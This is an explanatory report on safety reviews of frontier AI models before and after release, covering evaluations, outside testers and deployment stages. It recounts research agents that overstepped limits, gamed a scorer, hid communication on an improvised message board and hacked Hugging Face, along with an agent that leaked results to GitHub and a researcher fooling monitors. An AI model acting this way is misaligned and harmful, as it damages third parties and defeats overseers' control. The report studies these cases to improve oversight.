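# Safety review of frontier AI models before release, and what developers' stated aims have to do with it

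## How a frontier model is trained, tested and released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any developer has reached. The companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, check them for dangerous abilities and unwanted behaviour before release. Since 2023, some have also let outside organisations run tests. The companies write most of the rules for this work, pick most of the testers, and decide when the results are good enough.

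GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026, is a convenient example of the process. During testing, OpenAI concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without a person guiding each step, and it published a long account of its precautions.

### From training run to release

A model starts as a very large set of numbers called parameters. In pre-training, software repeatedly feeds the model text and other data and adjusts the parameters so that the model gets slightly better at predicting the next fragment of text. By the end, the model has absorbed a great deal of information but is hard to direct. In reinforcement learning, which comes next, the model attempts tasks such as repairing a program, a grader scores each attempt, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. According to OpenAI's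 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company uses this method to train its models to reason by producing a long chain of thought, similar to working notes, before they answer. Developers also train a model to refuse harmful requests and to stay within the limits a user has set. A training run is one continuous period of adjustment in either stage, and a single model may need several.

During training, the software periodically saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint. Every test is run on a checkpoint, so testing can begin before training ends, and the developer can prepare a variant just for testers. OpenAI gives some testers a "helpful-only" model, which has had extra training to answer any request, even a harmful one, because refusals would otherwise hide what the model is able to answer. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested Astra in that form,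 in an ordinary pre-release form, and in two configurations with protections switched on.

A test result applies only to the version of the model that was tested. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the protections around an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.5, in spring 2026, its experts needed six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting that defeats the protections across many kinds of request. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem, but the institute could not properly run the tests needed to confirm this for the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

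Staff usually get a new model before customers do. Internal deployment means using a model for real work inside the company. At OpenAI this includes programming by coding agents, which are systems that carry out long tasks with software tools. In July 2026, OpenAI agents (not Astra) broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity test. OpenAI then required an Astra-based model to pass a set of alignment tests before staff could use it. These tests check, among other things, whether the model respects restrictions. After the model passed, OpenAI deployed it on a restricted basis before making it more widely available to staff as a coding agent. The company also paused work that did not comply with the new rules and extended automatic monitoring to everything Astra did with tools, including during evaluations and training runs.

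The broadest testing comes shortly before release, when the developer has a near-final checkpoint and the safeguards that will accompany it. By then the developer may already be training the next model, about which outsiders know much less. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company paused some training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, and held back larger reinforcement learning runs for future versions of Astra for longer. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) described the slowdown as perhaps the first public case of a leading developer slowing a model specifically over cyber concerns. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August, six days before it released Astra.

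Release means making a model available to some or all people outside the developer, often in steps. OpenAI first released Astra to a limited set of organisations in Daybreak, its access programme for cyber defence. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026) reported that paying ChatGPT customers and software developers would follow "in the coming days". OpenAI limited the most powerful cyber functions to a small group of trusted testers. Testing continued after release. On 22 September OpenAI corrected Astra's health scores after finding that it had misconfigured the test, and by the end of the month it had added two sibling models and a line of always-on agents to the same safety report.

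### The terms of a safety review

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers push it to do its best. In one evaluation, OpenAI's experts gave Astra the source code of a widely used web browser and asked it to compromise the browser, but offered no ideas for doing so. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack against a build that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Elicitation refers to the prompts, tools and further training that testers use to bring out a model's full ability. Because better elicitation might bring out more, OpenAI treats its scores as a lower bound.

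A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. OpenAI placed models in simulated office tasks just after a second program had refused them permission for some action, and counted how often they tried to get round the refusal. At the highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, did so in 5% of runs and Astra in none. Frontier models can often tell an evaluation from real use, according to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, a think-tank paper. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, so such figures may understate how often models misbehave in practice.

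A safeguard is any measure that limits the harm a model can do. Astra's include trained refusals, classifiers that check answers and can block them, monitoring that can halt an agent mid-task, suspension of suspicious accounts, and restricted access to the riskiest functions. OpenAI runs many of its tests with the safeguards outside the model switched off, to see how the model behaves on its own. A safety review therefore covers both the model alone and the model with these safeguards in place, and a good result for one cannot be assumed to hold for the other.

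A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will require stronger safeguards. A model meets OpenAI's highest cyber threshold, "Critical", if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and develop working exploits for unknown flaws, at all levels of severity, in many well-defended real-world critical systems without human help. The second is to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a broad goal. For biology, the lower threshold, "High", covers meaningful help to a novice in creating a known severe threat, and "Critical" covers such things as helping an expert towards a new and highly dangerous one. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for cyber, High for biology and chemistry, and below High for the third category, the ability to speed up AI research.

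A safety framework is the published policy that sets these levels and the steps that follow when a model crosses one. OpenAI's is the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. Under OpenAI's procedure for Astra, a Safety Advisory Group received an internal report on the safeguards and made a recommendation. The company's leadership then judged the safeguards sufficient for release. The public sees a system card, published with the model, which gives the model's test results and the developer's safety judgement. Astra's system card summarises the internal safeguards report but omits details that might help an attacker.

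### Who does the reviewing

Developers do most of the testing and decide whether to release a model. A small group of independent organisations also contributes, each with its own speciality. METR, a non-profit, assesses how far models can act on their own and what risks follow. Developers give it free access and usage but do not pay it for this work. Apollo Research looks for deception and sabotage, and SecureBio covers biology. Transluce, a non-profit laboratory, says on 3Blue1Brown's recruitment page, *3b1b Talent*, that it builds tools for understanding and overseeing AI systems.

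Two government institutes also test models. The UK AI Security Institute examines dangerous capabilities, safeguards and, increasingly, behaviour. Its American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. It is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after a presidential order of September 2026 told federal agencies to say "Super Intelligence" for AI. CAISSI is part of NIST, the US standards agency. It works through voluntary agreements and concentrates on cyber, biological and chemical risks, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's, according to figures in Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

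Unlike these institutes, regulators apply binding law. The most prominent is the European Commission, which enforces the EU's AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models. The Act's accompanying code of practice calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators but does not specify what that means, as Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out.

### Outside testing since GPT-4

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says the company has supported independent evaluations of early checkpoints before release since it launched GPT-4 in March 2023. It describes three forms of this work. In the first, an outside team tests the model using its own methods. In the second, outsiders review OpenAI's methods instead of repeating its experiments. OpenAI chose this form for gpt-oss, a model whose parameters anyone can download, when it wanted to know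 how dangerous a malicious user could make the model by further training; few organisations outside the big developers could have run that experiment. In the third, specialists try the model themselves. Biologists, for instance, worked through their own scenarios with a helpful-only model and scored how much it would help a novice.

METR lists fifteen evaluation reports up to late September 2026. The first, dated 17 March 2023, covers GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and the next came in August 2024. Two more followed that year, then nine in 2025 and two in 2026. METR produced twelve of the fifteen in partnership with a developer. The other three, on Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, had no company involvement. The list is not limited to tests before release, and METR's report on GPT-4o appeared almost three months after the model went on the market. The list has no entry for Astra.

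Meanwhile, the number of outside organisations testing each model grew. In a 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI named five outside testers for its model o3: METR, Apollo Research, the security firm Pattern Labs, and the American and British government institutes. They received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates. The practice was far from universal. In the same survey, xAI said it had commissioned no such testing, and the Chinese developer Zhipu declined to name its testers.

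For Astra, OpenAI reports the following outside work.

| Tester | Subject of the test | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Attacks on targets outside the assigned task; sabotage of safety research | Simulated networks and a simulated AI company |
| Apollo Research | Strategic deception and sabotage | Near-final version, three days |
| SecureBio | Biological knowledge and laboratory-style tasks; refusals | Versions with and without safeguards |
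| Irregular | Offensive cyber capability | Closed environments without public internet access |
| Gray Swan | Resistance to malicious instructions hidden in web pages, files and the like | Version with safeguards on |
| Four private firms, unnamed | Jailbreaks | Special access showing which safeguard had blocked a request |

Such tests can qualify a developer's own findings. OpenAI's experts had watched Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Irregular also found serious flaws in real products with Astra's help, but its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that these abilities did not extend to successful attacks on fully hardened targets. The two results do not contradict each other, because the targets differed, but OpenAI's findings alone would have given readers a simpler picture.

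Outside testers have not been given more time as their number has grown. METR had three weeks with GPT-5 in the summer of 2025 and two with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that November, and SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to dates collected from published reports in miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Apollo had three days with Astra. These periods do not establish a steady decline, because the organisations do different work and Anthropic gave METR only about a week with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as early as February 2025. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it found were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because the testing period was so short and the model so often remarked on being tested.

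In 2026 outside assessors also began to examine more than the models about to be released. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* gives the results of a pilot study of the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. By late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies.

The first of three questions is how far that widening should go. Before a developer releases a frontier model, should a safety review examine only the finished product, or also the earlier checkpoints, the internal uses and the company's own practices? Second, many developers say they are trying to reach general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of intellectual work. Does that stated aim add to the pressure to release, and should it affect what reviewers test? Third, what can people outside a company verify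 about a training run still in progress without relying on the company's word?

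## What counts as deployment

Deployment means putting a model to use, but in AI safety the word often refers only to public release. METR acknowledged in January 2025, in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, that company safety policies and outside testers, including METR itself, had long concentrated on checking models before public release. Legal usage is also unsettled. California's SB 53, a state law on frontier AI, requires developers to review their precautions when they decide "to deploy a frontier model or use it extensively internally", according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. This wording treats internal use as separate from deployment.

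For a safety review, the label matters less than what a model can reach and whether the developer can reverse the exposure. The table lists five stages. A model may skip some of them, and a research model may never leave the company. A model's "weights" are its parameters.

| Stage | What it exposes | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|
| Training with tool access | Internal systems, and outside ones if isolation fails; the weights, to theft | Partly. It can stop the run, but the weights still exist |
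| Internal deployment | Company code, research and secrets; misuse by staff | Partly. It can withdraw the model, but the model's past work remains in the company's code |
| Release to selected partners | The partners' systems and anyone a partner might target | Mostly, by ending access |
| General release | Misuse by anyone who signs up | Mostly, though harmful information already given out stays out |
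| Publication of weights | Misuse by anyone with suitable hardware, who can also train the safeguards away | No. It cannot recall the copies |

METR considers training much less reversible than internal use or public access through a company's servers, even though training looks like the safest of these stages. A developer can end the risks from staff or customers using a model by withdrawing it, but a thief can still copy the weights.

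Internal deployment is the stage outsiders see least, and it has grown quickly. According to Transformer, Anthropic said in June 2026 that Claude wrote over 80% of its internal code. OpenAI disclosed that the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code had risen a hundredfold in six months. One unreleased OpenAI model, told to keep its benchmark results private, got onto the internet and posted them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. OpenAI withdrew the model, improved its safeguards and returned it to staff. The public learned of the posting at least ten weeks after it happened.

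### The argument for earlier review

The case against relying on a test at release has three premises:

1. Serious harm can occur before release.
2. Some of that harm depends on how the company behaves as well as on the model.
3. A test of the final checkpoint covers neither the earlier period nor the company's behaviour.

If all three hold, such a test cannot be the whole of a safety review, however well the testers carry it out.

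METR compared models with ordinary products to argue that harm can come before release. A car or a toy mainly endangers the person who buys it, so it makes sense to check it before sale. But a powerful model can endanger third parties while only its developer has access to it. METR thought dangerous pathogens were a closer comparison, since researchers who study them must take strong security measures from the start. It described three routes to harm: someone could steal the weights, employees could secretly misuse the model, or the model could pursue goals that nobody intended, for instance by sabotaging research or copying its own weights out of the company. The third could also happen during training.

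Testing an unfinished model in-house could harm people outside the company, although in-house tests in other industries usually don't. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the risk in an interview with Transformer to an aeroplane crashing during a test flight and landing on people on the ground. A model that writes the code for experiments could also alter a few results or steer researchers towards dead ends, and staff might not notice because research is so uncertain. Since such models now help to build and monitor their successors, the tampering could also affect the next model's safety evidence.

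In its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR studied the role of company behaviour. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, including how they used those models. METR examined whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It assessed separately whether agents had the ability to do this, whether they would try, and whether the companies' safeguards would stop them.

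METR judged agents' ability with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. Agents could complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, if progress was easy to check. They did much worse when a task required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent.

To judge whether agents would try, METR relied on actual incidents, some public and some reported privately by the companies, and on cheating in its own tests. It gave little weight to staged demonstrations. When tasks were hard, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish or appear to finish. METR knew of no agent that, outside artificial scenarios, had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

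In the most unusual part, the test of safeguards, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic, acted as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes, whereas they can read a model's written reasoning. With access to the notes, they would have caught the researcher almost immediately. METR concluded that current models would have great difficulty defeating the monitors as the researcher did.

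METR judged that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a high-priority effort to shut it down. It expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Whether a large deployment would be caught depends on the company as much as on the model, because someone has to suspect a problem and start the investigation. METR also concluded that periodically assessing a whole company was much more promising for misalignment risks than assessing one model at its release. METR was judging its own method, but the assessment did produce findings about four companies' internal agents that no set of release tests could have supplied.

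A later review followed the same pattern. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models it had on 15 July, and METR checked the section on automated research against a private version and extensive unpublished data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from those models was low. It also thought they might plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

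A test of the final checkpoint leaves out evidence from training and internal use. Apollo Research plans to check four claims in one of the pilots now placing outside evaluators inside OpenAI. The blogger thezvi quotes them in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*: training gave the models no incentive for subversion, strong evaluations do not elicit subversion, models have not attempted it during internal use, and the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable. Someone with only the finished model could test the claim about evaluations and part of the claim about reasoning. The other two require training records and logs of internal use. Those logs also help with the problem of models recognising tests, because they record ordinary work.

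### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026 OpenAI began reinforcement learning runs for several research models it did not intend to release. Many of the training tasks gave the agents no internet access or way to contact one another. On 12 May an agent left a note for others in a shared internal software service, which became an improvised message board. Two weeks later an agent reached the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives these dates and describes what staff missed. An internal team noticed the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, but on-call staff decided that the evaluation under way could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In early July the agents' activity knocked the service out. The security team rebuilt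 it, which happened to wipe the board. The people leading the response did not know that the board existed or what it meant, and by 8 July the agents had made another.

The agents were then working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. Some of those 198 may be impossible, and they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Between 11 and 13 July the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. About 1,200 agents exchanged some 70,000 messages, and about 700 joined the attack (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). Axios reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, took full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories. They also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could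 read 956 stored secrets.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, and on 20 July it established that its agents were responsible.

OpenAI invited two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety laboratory, to investigate the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days' work at OpenAI. They found that the agents already had a way of producing answers without solving the tasks. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make those answers look legitimate. OpenAI found in its own inquiry that the scorer it was using did not make the check the agents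 were trying to defeat, so the attack could not have raised their scores. Some agents recognised that the attack was unauthorised and refused to take part.

The incident confirms the argument for earlier review as far as timing is concerned. The model that drove the attack was a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, so a review tied to release would never have taken place. METR had published a pre-deployment evaluation of the other model involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 26 June, about two weeks before the break-in. The seriousness of the harm is more debatable. OpenAI says the events did not affect its customers' data and calls the incident a "warning shot".

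The evidence on company practice is stronger still. The evaluation ran without the protections that OpenAI puts around its public products. In a later experiment, OpenAI found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's standing instructions and surrounding software. The evaluation also ran without the monitors that read agents' reasoning. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate should be treated with some caution because it describes the system OpenAI had in August, after weeks of studying this failure.

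The record on the limits of a final test is mixed. OpenAI found that complex cheating and unauthorised communication became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that training sometimes rewarded the cheating. Someone testing the finished model would see the behaviour but not its origin or the warnings in May and June. However, an evaluation did expose the behaviour, though it harmed Hugging Face in the process.

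The account of how the habit arose also relies on OpenAI's own statements. The outside investigators covered 26 June to 13 July, so they did not examine the training in May. METR has since called for investigations into whether particular reinforcement learning runs caused an incident and whether the developer's remedies address the cause. Such work could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

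California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack on 16 November. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he called the attack one of 80 known incidents and the predictable result of a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. No court has tested the allegations. In the weeks after the attack, Anthropic and Meta reported that their own models had hacked real systems during testing. If the problem is as common as OpenAI says, that is a reason to examine other companies' practices too.

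### Objections to earlier review

Unfinished models change so often that a result from the middle of a training run may be out of date within days, and nobody will use most checkpoints. This is a good reason not to test every checkpoint, and hardly anyone proposes to. UK AISI suggests testing after significant changes, for example when a model in training beats the previous best on general benchmarks, or when a developer connects a deployed model to new tools. Unlike later tests, early ones help the developer decide whether to give the version being tested access to tools or let staff use it, and the results are current for that decision.

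Early tests take time, and delay is expensive. OpenAI says that the pause and the new controls after the incident slowed its frontier research at significant cost. Early tests can also mislead, because a weak score may only mean that the model has not finished learning, and a worrying habit may disappear with later training. The Hugging Face case shows that a test for dangerous capabilities can itself be dangerous, a problem that advocates of earlier testing have to address. OpenAI had reduced the safeguards to learn what the models could do, and testing sooner under the same conditions would have moved the risk to an earlier date. The isolation and monitoring around a test therefore need review before the test begins.

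METR's 2025 proposals partly allow for this. METR asked for better forecasts of what models will be able to do, stronger protection of weights, monitoring of internal use, and public disclosure of how companies make these decisions. At a minimum, it wanted testing to check for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

The case for testing at release is strongest for misuse. An internal model may have a few thousand users, all known to the company, while anyone with an account, including criminals, can use a public one. METR accepts that a framework built around release makes sense if most of the risk comes from malicious customers or mass adoption. It also accepts that testing before release can prevent many harms, such as cybercrime through a public service or the spread of knowledge about weapons of mass destruction, and is probably necessary, but it objects to treating an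 unreleased model as completely safe.

OpenAI no longer treats release as the only point that needs a check. It requires monitoring in Astra's training and evaluations, and the same monitoring covers other models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when they use tools. The company has also proposed safety cases for training itself.

There is less agreement on how much of this work should go to outsiders. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, regards outside assessment as a complement to internal work, most valuable when a model nears or reaches a capability threshold or when a developer introduces a new kind of safeguard. Apollo Research concedes that developers understand their own training runs far better than outsiders do. But it argues that detecting scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer's intentions, takes expertise that product development does not require,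 and that one outside group could develop this expertise and use it at several companies. Apollo says this would work only if outside assessment of training runs became the norm, because one cooperative developer would not be enough.

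## Testing what a model is able to do

A capability evaluation starts from a possible harm and works back to something a tester can measure. Suppose a developer worries that a criminal with little skill could use its model to take over a company's computer network. An evaluator would go through five steps:

1. Describe how the harm would come about. The criminal gets into one machine, steals passwords, moves to other machines and ends up in control of the network.
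2. Find the ability that the criminal lacks and the model might supply. Here it is the ability to carry a long attack through without expert help.
3. Choose tasks that stand in for the real thing, such as breaking into a simulated network.
4. Elicit the model's best performance on those tasks.
5. Compare the result with the developer's capability threshold.

Any of these steps can go wrong. The description of the harm may leave out a way it could happen. A review limited to malicious customers, for example, would have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which no person intended. The evaluator may also test the wrong ability. Biology tests mostly measure knowledge, but if novices fail in the laboratory because they lack practical skill, a high-scoring model may help them less than its score suggests.

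Stand-in tasks can differ from the real activity in important ways. DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, is the first test from a partnership between CAISSI and the company Scale AI. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale ran it on about 30 models, which typically got half the answers right, and the best got about 67%. Scale keeps the questions private because models learn the answers to tests that circulate widely. Even with private questions, the scores measure what a model knows about chemistry, and a novice working in a lab needs more than that knowledge.

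Tests of software skill have a similar weakness. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work: a program scores the answers, no other agents are involved, resources are rarely scarce, and mistakes seldom have consequences. In a real attack on a well-run company, defenders react and a clumsy move can end the attack, so success on these tasks may exaggerate the danger.

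Test results are hard to compare with a threshold because developers mostly define thresholds in words rather than numbers. OpenAI's "High" level for biology refers to meaningful help to a novice, and biologists have not agreed on how much help is meaningful. Two reviewers could therefore accept the same test results but disagree about whether the model had reached the threshold.

### Bringing out the model's full ability

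In these tests, a success is stronger evidence than a failure. A model that breaks into the simulated network once, without cheating, is able to do it. If the model fails, it may lack the ability, or the tester may not have elicited it, and the score alone doesn't show which. A poor score is therefore reassuring only if the elicitation was strong. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers that evaluate AI, argues that a claim about ability made without describing the elicitation is a claim about one test configuration.

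A model's score can depend heavily on how the test is set up. ARC-AGI-3 puts a model into unfamiliar games without instructions and measures whether it can work out the rules. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup, which removes the model's reasoning after every move, and the same model scored 99.9% in a setup that let it keep that reasoning.

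In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) systematically studied one part of elicitation, how long a model may work, measured in tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). They gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI between ten and a thousand times the usual token budget on tests of software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge. The models could summarise their earlier work when they ran short of room, and could submit up to 999 answers to each task. The team also reanalysed earlier data on hacking.

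On several of the tests, scores kept rising well past the usual budget. Newer models generally scored higher at large budgets, solving harder tasks and doing so more reliably. An evaluator who uses a small fixed budget may therefore underestimate each new generation by more than the last. McFadyen and colleagues compare the usual practice to testing a human expert under severe time pressure, and they want evaluators to publish a curve of performance against budget instead of a single score. Such a curve would indicate what actors with different resources could do, from a poorly funded criminal at the low end to a state or a rich company at the high end.

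In half of the main runs, the model learned after each submission whether its answer was correct. This is fairly realistic for computer attacks, since an attacker usually finds out quickly whether an attack has worked. It is less realistic for chemistry or biology, where a mistake can stay hidden for days.

Refusals also hide ability, so OpenAI gives some testers a helpful-only model. The company's Preparedness Framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), calls for capability tests to use a version with a "negligible rate of safety-based refusals" and the best available supporting software.

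The unrestricted model's scores are relevant to a release even though customers will never get that version, because customers can find jailbreaks and a thief with the weights can train the refusals away. Reviewers also need to know how much harm the model could do without safeguards before they can judge whether the safeguards are strong enough, since weak safeguards matter little if the unrestricted model can do nothing dangerous.

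Even a version of a model that refuses nothing may not show everything it can do, because models can deliberately underperform in tests. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) concludes that developers should publish their results as lower bounds and disclose how they elicited them. It also concludes that the best argument for restricting access is that a developer that cannot tell how much other people will get out of a model has good reason to limit who can use it.

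### How much a clean record rules out

If the model never succeeds even with the best possible elicitation, how much this rules out depends on the number of attempts.

Let p be the chance that the model succeeds on any one attempt, and suppose the attempts are independent. The chance of no success in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

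Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n.

If a model fails a task in all of a hundred runs, its true success rate may well be zero, but testers cannot confidently rule out a rate as high as about 3%. A model that succeeds 3% of the time would still fail all hundred runs about one time in twenty.

| Runs without a success | Highest success rate still allowed | Successes at that rate in a million attempts |
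|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 260,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

If a public model were used a million times and one use in a thousand were an attempt at something dangerous, a 3% success rate would mean 30 successes, not the 30,000 there would be if every use were such an attempt. But a low success rate gives little protection when attempts take little effort and failure has no consequences, because an attacker can keep trying. At 3% per attempt, 23 attempts give a better than even chance of at least one success, and 100 attempts give about 95%.

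The calculation also overstates the strength of the evidence, because real test runs are rarely independent. Ten runs on each of ten tasks don't amount to a hundred independent tests, since one broken tool can make them all fail together. The bound also doesn't cover kinds of task that nobody tried. No evaluator can run three million day-long hacking attempts before a release, so a developer that wants to show that successes will be extremely rare needs another argument, such as that its monitoring cuts off an account after a few suspicious attempts.

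### A simulated attack on a company network

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, from first exploration to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, by AISI, reports that the model completed an average of 22 steps, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, and performance was still rising at that limit.

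Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes in ten are consistent with any true rate from about 7% to 65%. Opus 4.6 never completed the network in ten attempts, but by the calculation above it might still do so up to a quarter of the time.

For a release decision, though, the three successes matter more than the exact rate. AISI concluded that the model could at least attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. It would not say whether the model could attack well-defended networks, because the simulated network had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The result therefore supports restricting access or adding strong safeguards, although it is not enough to claim that the model could break into a bank.

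Some sceptics thought Anthropic had exaggerated what Mythos could do. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes one of their arguments, that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on a range of cyber tests. On The Last Ones, both models succeeded 3 times in 10. These results are a good argument against treating Mythos as unique, but they aren't reassuring, because they show that the ability is more widespread.

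AISI later received a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. The rise from three to six completions on The Last Ones could be luck. The success on Cooling Tower is better evidence of a real gain, since no model had completed it before. Anyone making a release decision based only on tests of the older checkpoint would have underestimated the newer one.

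### Novices in a biology laboratory

Most biology evaluations consist of questions for a model, but Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested people in a laboratory for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston with almost no laboratory experience and randomly assigned 76 of them to a group that could use the internet but no AI. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

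For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus they tried to make was a common laboratory type not known to cause disease. They received goals but no instructions, and had to work out which materials to ask for. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%), but the difference just missed the usual standard of statistical significance. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate stages the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants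 in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

So few participants completed the core tasks that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues calculate that if AI had doubled the odds of completing them, the trial would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. The main result is therefore better read as "no large benefit" than as "no benefit". Participants also used AI much as ordinary novices would, with four hours of training, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to a model. The trial therefore does not show what a more skilful user might have achieved.

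The trial is good evidence that releasing the models of mid-2025 did not suddenly enable large numbers of untrained people to do this kind of work, but it is weak evidence about a release in late 2026. Hong and colleagues warn against using it to estimate the worst case, and point to newer tools that make fewer errors. They published in February 2026, six months after the last session, while outside testers usually get days or weeks with a new model. A developer cannot wait for a trial of this kind before each release, but its results can correct the assumptions behind faster tests.

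The British government has drawn a more worrying conclusion from AISI's work. DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a ministry press release of December 2025, says that models were helping non-experts succeed at laboratory work previously out of their reach. The better results at growing cells among people who used AI fit that description. But over half of the people without AI also grew cells, so without a comparison group, evaluators could easily credit the model with successes that people could have achieved with a search engine and some patience.

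### A measurement distorted by cheating

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon. METR defines a software task's length as the time a skilled person would need to complete it, and fits a curve to a model's successes and failures. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time.

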